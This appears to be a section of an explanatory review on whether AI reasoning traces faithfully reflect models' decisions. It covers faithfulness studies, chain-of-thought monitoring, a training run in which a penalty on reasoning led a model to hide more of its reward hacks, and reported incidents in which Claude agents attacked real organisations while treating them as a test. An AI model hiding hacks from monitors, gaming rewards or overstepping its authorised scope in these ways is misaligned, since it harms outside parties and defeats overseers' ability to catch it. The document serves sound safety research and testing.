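### Faithfulness under an opposing argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, judge faithfulness from the model's text alone. They ask a question and note which position the trace and the answer take. They then ask it again with a flawed argument for a different answer already in the trace. The model counts as faithful on that question if it meets three conditions:

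- In the original response, the trace, any explanation and the answer all take the same position, or the text gives a specific reason for changing it.
- The response that follows the inserted argument is consistent in the same way.
- The inserted argument changes the position of the later reasoning, the answer or both.

For example, when asked whether 91 is prime, the model originally finds that 91 = 7 × 13 and answers no. The inserted argument is that 91 is prime because 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it.

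| What the model does next | Consistent | Position changed | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that 91 is prime and answers yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees that 91 is prime but answers no, without explanation | No | Yes | No |
| Points out that 7 divides 91 and answers no | Yes | No | No |

Han and colleagues built 7,186 such items across seven tasks and tested 12 open reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments and labelled the positions, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 95% of the time. Overall, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The share of faithful results ranged from 26.1% for Magistral Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. It was 24.2% in programming, 28.1% in mathematics and 70.2% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct a wrong step before it can finish a calculation, and often does so without mentioning it, whereas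 a legal question allows several defensible arguments.

Most failures occurred after the inserted argument, and inconsistency was comparatively rare in the original responses, so the figure of 49.7% does not mean that half of all ordinary traces misrepresent the model's reasoning. Under the formula, a model also fails if it openly corrects the argument and returns to its first answer, which most people would consider ideal, while a model that follows the argument to a wrong answer passes. A model can therefore score low even if it recovers well in the way that von Recum and colleagues measured.

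The most common failure was inconsistency, where the reasoning trace supports one answer but the model gives another. When this happens, a reader can't tell what supports the model's answer, even if it is right.

The training method seems to matter. Han and colleagues compared models from two families before and after reinforcement learning. In models first trained on example traces, reinforcement learning lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B. A reward for right answers does little to encourage coherent traces. But a version of MiMo-7B trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 58.7%, close to the base model's 59.3%, so reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

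Accuracy is not a good measure of faithfulness either. After adjusting for model and task, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two, which could be due to chance.

### When the trace contains checks

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes re-examines a question that it has, in effect, already decided. When Boppana and colleagues asked it what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Their probe, which predicts the final answer from the model's activations, was over 90% confident throughout. On a question about Python code, the probe first predicted an answer based on an older version of the language. Its prediction changed when the trace noted how the newer version differs, so this trace, unlike the first, records the model making its decision.

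Of 522 responses to general-knowledge questions, 215 resembled the first example, with the probe at 90% or more throughout. These contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Such steps are therefore more than twice as common when the model is unsure, but the paper's summary that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts is too strong. If the traces in both groups were equally long, about a quarter of these steps came from the 215 responses where the probe stayed at 90% or more.

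A check that confirms a settled answer can still be useful, since it might have found an error. But a reader should not treat five checks as five independent confirmations.

A model can also write down a correct rule and then break it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and state at each turn their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed for a call to break even, their rule for choosing an action, and their decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a 42% chance of winning and a break-even chance of 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the break-even chance by more than 5 percentage points. It called instead, giving the hand's marginal strength as its reason.

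Such departures from a stated rule made up about a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, but only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model. In Haiku, 99.5% of them were too cautious. Arithmetic slips would go in both directions, so this suggests that hedging overrode the rule. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced these departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

The models nearly always carried out the decisions they stated, contradicting them in only 0.7 to 1.8% of cases. When Wang inferred the decision from phrases such as "best to call", the apparent contradiction rate was 22 to 26% in the two models where this was possible, largely because the method picked up options the model had mentioned in passing. A crude reading of traces can therefore make a model look much less faithful than it is.

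### When the trace shows no doubt

A model may express no doubt in its reasoning trace because it has good reason to be confident, but irrelevant context or a confidently worded paraphrase can also suppress doubt. Stated confidence is often badly calibrated. A model may also leave out something that influenced it, either because it can't identify the influence or because its training didn't reward mentioning it.

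Jiang and colleagues' study of steering words illustrates the first possibility. Models in the study often denied that deleting a word would change what they wrote next. In one example, the model gave "complete" a 14.4% probability. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered this to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1%.

Human annotators looked at 150 words that one model had dismissed in this way and agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. The model's denials were therefore mostly sensible judgements of what *should* matter, but they were wrong as predictions of its own behaviour.

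Jiang and colleagues also removed words from the prompt and measured the effect on the whole response. They selected words whose removal changed the average log-probability per token by at least 0.1, or roughly 10% in a typical token's probability. For 9.1 to 68.0% of these words, depending on the model and test, the model denied that its response depended on the word. Larger models in the same family were not consistently better at recognizing this dependence.

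These results are good evidence against trusting a model's account of what influenced it. They are weaker evidence that whole answers depend on stray words. In the example, "complete" and "significant" were nearly tied, so a small disturbance could reverse their order, and the argument might have continued much the same way.

Models mention more obvious influences far more often. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

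| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The trace is therefore much more informative than the answer alone. In an extreme example, GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in its traces in 93.0% of 819 cases but never in its final answers.

However, Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", and a model can use such a word without admitting any influence. For example, it may mention the professor and then present its own argument for the same answer, as if the opinion had played no part. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same models on the same questions, but used pattern matching and a panel of language models to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.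 For the professor's opinion, the judges found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, whereas keywords appeared somewhere in 97.6%.

### Reading traces to monitor models

Developers read traces for signs of bad intentions as well as bad reasoning. Because there are so many traces, they use a monitor, an automated system that flags suspicious ones so that people can investigate or software can block the action. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a large group with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why monitoring can work.

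One reason is necessity, because models can't do long chains of dependent steps without writing something down. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed series of layers, and results from a late layer can return to an early one only through a token the model writes. A sufficiently long chain must therefore pass through the trace, and models usually write it in ordinary language because they learned from human text. The other reason is propensity. Models often write their reasoning down even when they don't need to, and some have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before misbehaving.

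Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its internal answer on hard science questions but lagged behind it on general knowledge questions, which fits the necessity argument. That argument suggests that monitoring will work best against harm that requires long planning. Korbak and colleagues accept that some serious harm may need little reasoning, and that a trace can look harmless while the relevant reasoning happens elsewhere.

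The argument is less useful for judging whether an answer is sound. A monitor can catch a harmful plan by finding it in the trace, but a reader who wants to trust an answer has to know that the model made every necessary check, and a skipped check leaves nothing to find. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures, legibility (whether a person can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning behind the answer). Both have the same limit, because a clear and complete account of careless reasoning would score well on them.

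Korbak and colleagues call monitoring fragile because changes in how models are developed could make traces less informative. Much more reinforcement learning might move models away from readable language. New architectures might reason without writing anything. Training that rewards traces for looking a certain way might change what the model writes without changing what it does.

Google reported a small accident of the last kind in October 2026. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a later model, gives the results, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. Over the course of training:

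- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent
- features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If hacking rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

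In a comparable run where the penalty could not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Even after this training, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, which supports the case that imperfect traces are worth reading. A finding about Gemini 4 Argon also supports it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's report, that Gemini's traces are readable by default. Gemini can often evade a monitor when it has a reason to, but it then does worse on hard tasks, as we would expect from the necessity argument.

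Some optimism about the answers themselves is also reasonable. Strong models often recover from errors that testers insert, and the newest ones plan much more reliably than their predecessors. So a trace can contain a mistake, or lack an explicit correction, and still end in a right answer. But recovery is least certain on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where users have the most reason to consult the trace.

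Developers can use probes to supplement the reasoning text. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once a probe was 95% confident, and used 68% fewer tokens on general-knowledge questions while retaining 97% of the original accuracy. Readers could use a similar probe to identify later checks in a trace that were unlikely to change the answer. But the method requires access to the model's activations, and the tests used only multiple-choice questions.

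### From benchmark to use

Most benchmarks pose each problem alone, and a model that checks its work under those conditions can check less when the same problem comes up in a long conversation. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, though it is unclear how much this affects the results.

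The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, had serious consequences in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

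In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions to install a software package that did not exist, so it considered publishing a malicious one under that name. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* reports that the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise some security certificates and thought the date, 2026, was artificial. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

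Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the name of its fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but in two it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four runs. An internal research model stopped on its own after scanning about 9,000 real targets.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 expressed much less doubt. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model had accidentally broken its intended target and tried eight times to abandon the task before attacking another machine. Only 1% of its reasoning blocks considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it never gave that as the likely explanation. Its trace may therefore have been quite faithful, and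 the necessary check was missing.

These cases show that a model's reasoning can include a doubt that should change its actions, followed by arguments for dismissing that doubt. They do not show that the mechanisms from the laboratory studies were involved. The false statement about a simulation concerned the task directly, so it was not irrelevant context, and it gave the models some reason to discount the evidence. No one ran the same exercises without that statement, and nobody has reported measurements of the models' internal confidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In an earlier statement about the first three incidents, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the company warned against drawing firm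 conclusions from isolated cases.

A revealing trace can prevent harm only if a person or a monitor reads it in time. The traces helped Anthropic reconstruct what had happened, but only long afterwards. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some that involved internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them.

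### Practical tests for users

People should test a model in the setting where they will use it, with the same instructions, documents, tools and length of conversation. The most informative test is to give the model the same problems both alone and in that setting, then compare the results problem by problem. If the model solves 24 of 200 problems only when given them alone and another 8 only in that setting, its accuracy is 8 percentage points lower in that setting. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

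Repeated runs are necessary because a model may make a check in one run and skip it in the next. If it skips an essential check in 5% of runs, 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of revealing the problem, and 59 runs are needed for a 95% chance. Agreement between runs is useful but not conclusive, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

The best evidence that an answer is correct comes from outside the model. A user can run the code on new test cases, substitute a solution into the original equation, validate a plan with software or look up a cited fact. Asking the same model to confirm its answer provides much weaker evidence, because it may miss its own error. For agents, the equivalent safeguard is a restriction that does not depend on the model's judgement. In Anthropic's exercises, a working block on internet access would have prevented the attacks regardless of how the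 models interpreted their surroundings.

Accuracy alone can hide a loss of checking, especially on easy problems, so testers should also record what the model does. Useful measures include how often it finishes, how much it writes after its first candidate answer, and how often a check changes a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. It helps to have the model state its decision in a fixed format, as Wang did, so that software does not have to infer it from the surrounding text. Developers should be wary of using any of these measures as a training reward, because a model could learn to write more checks without using them better.
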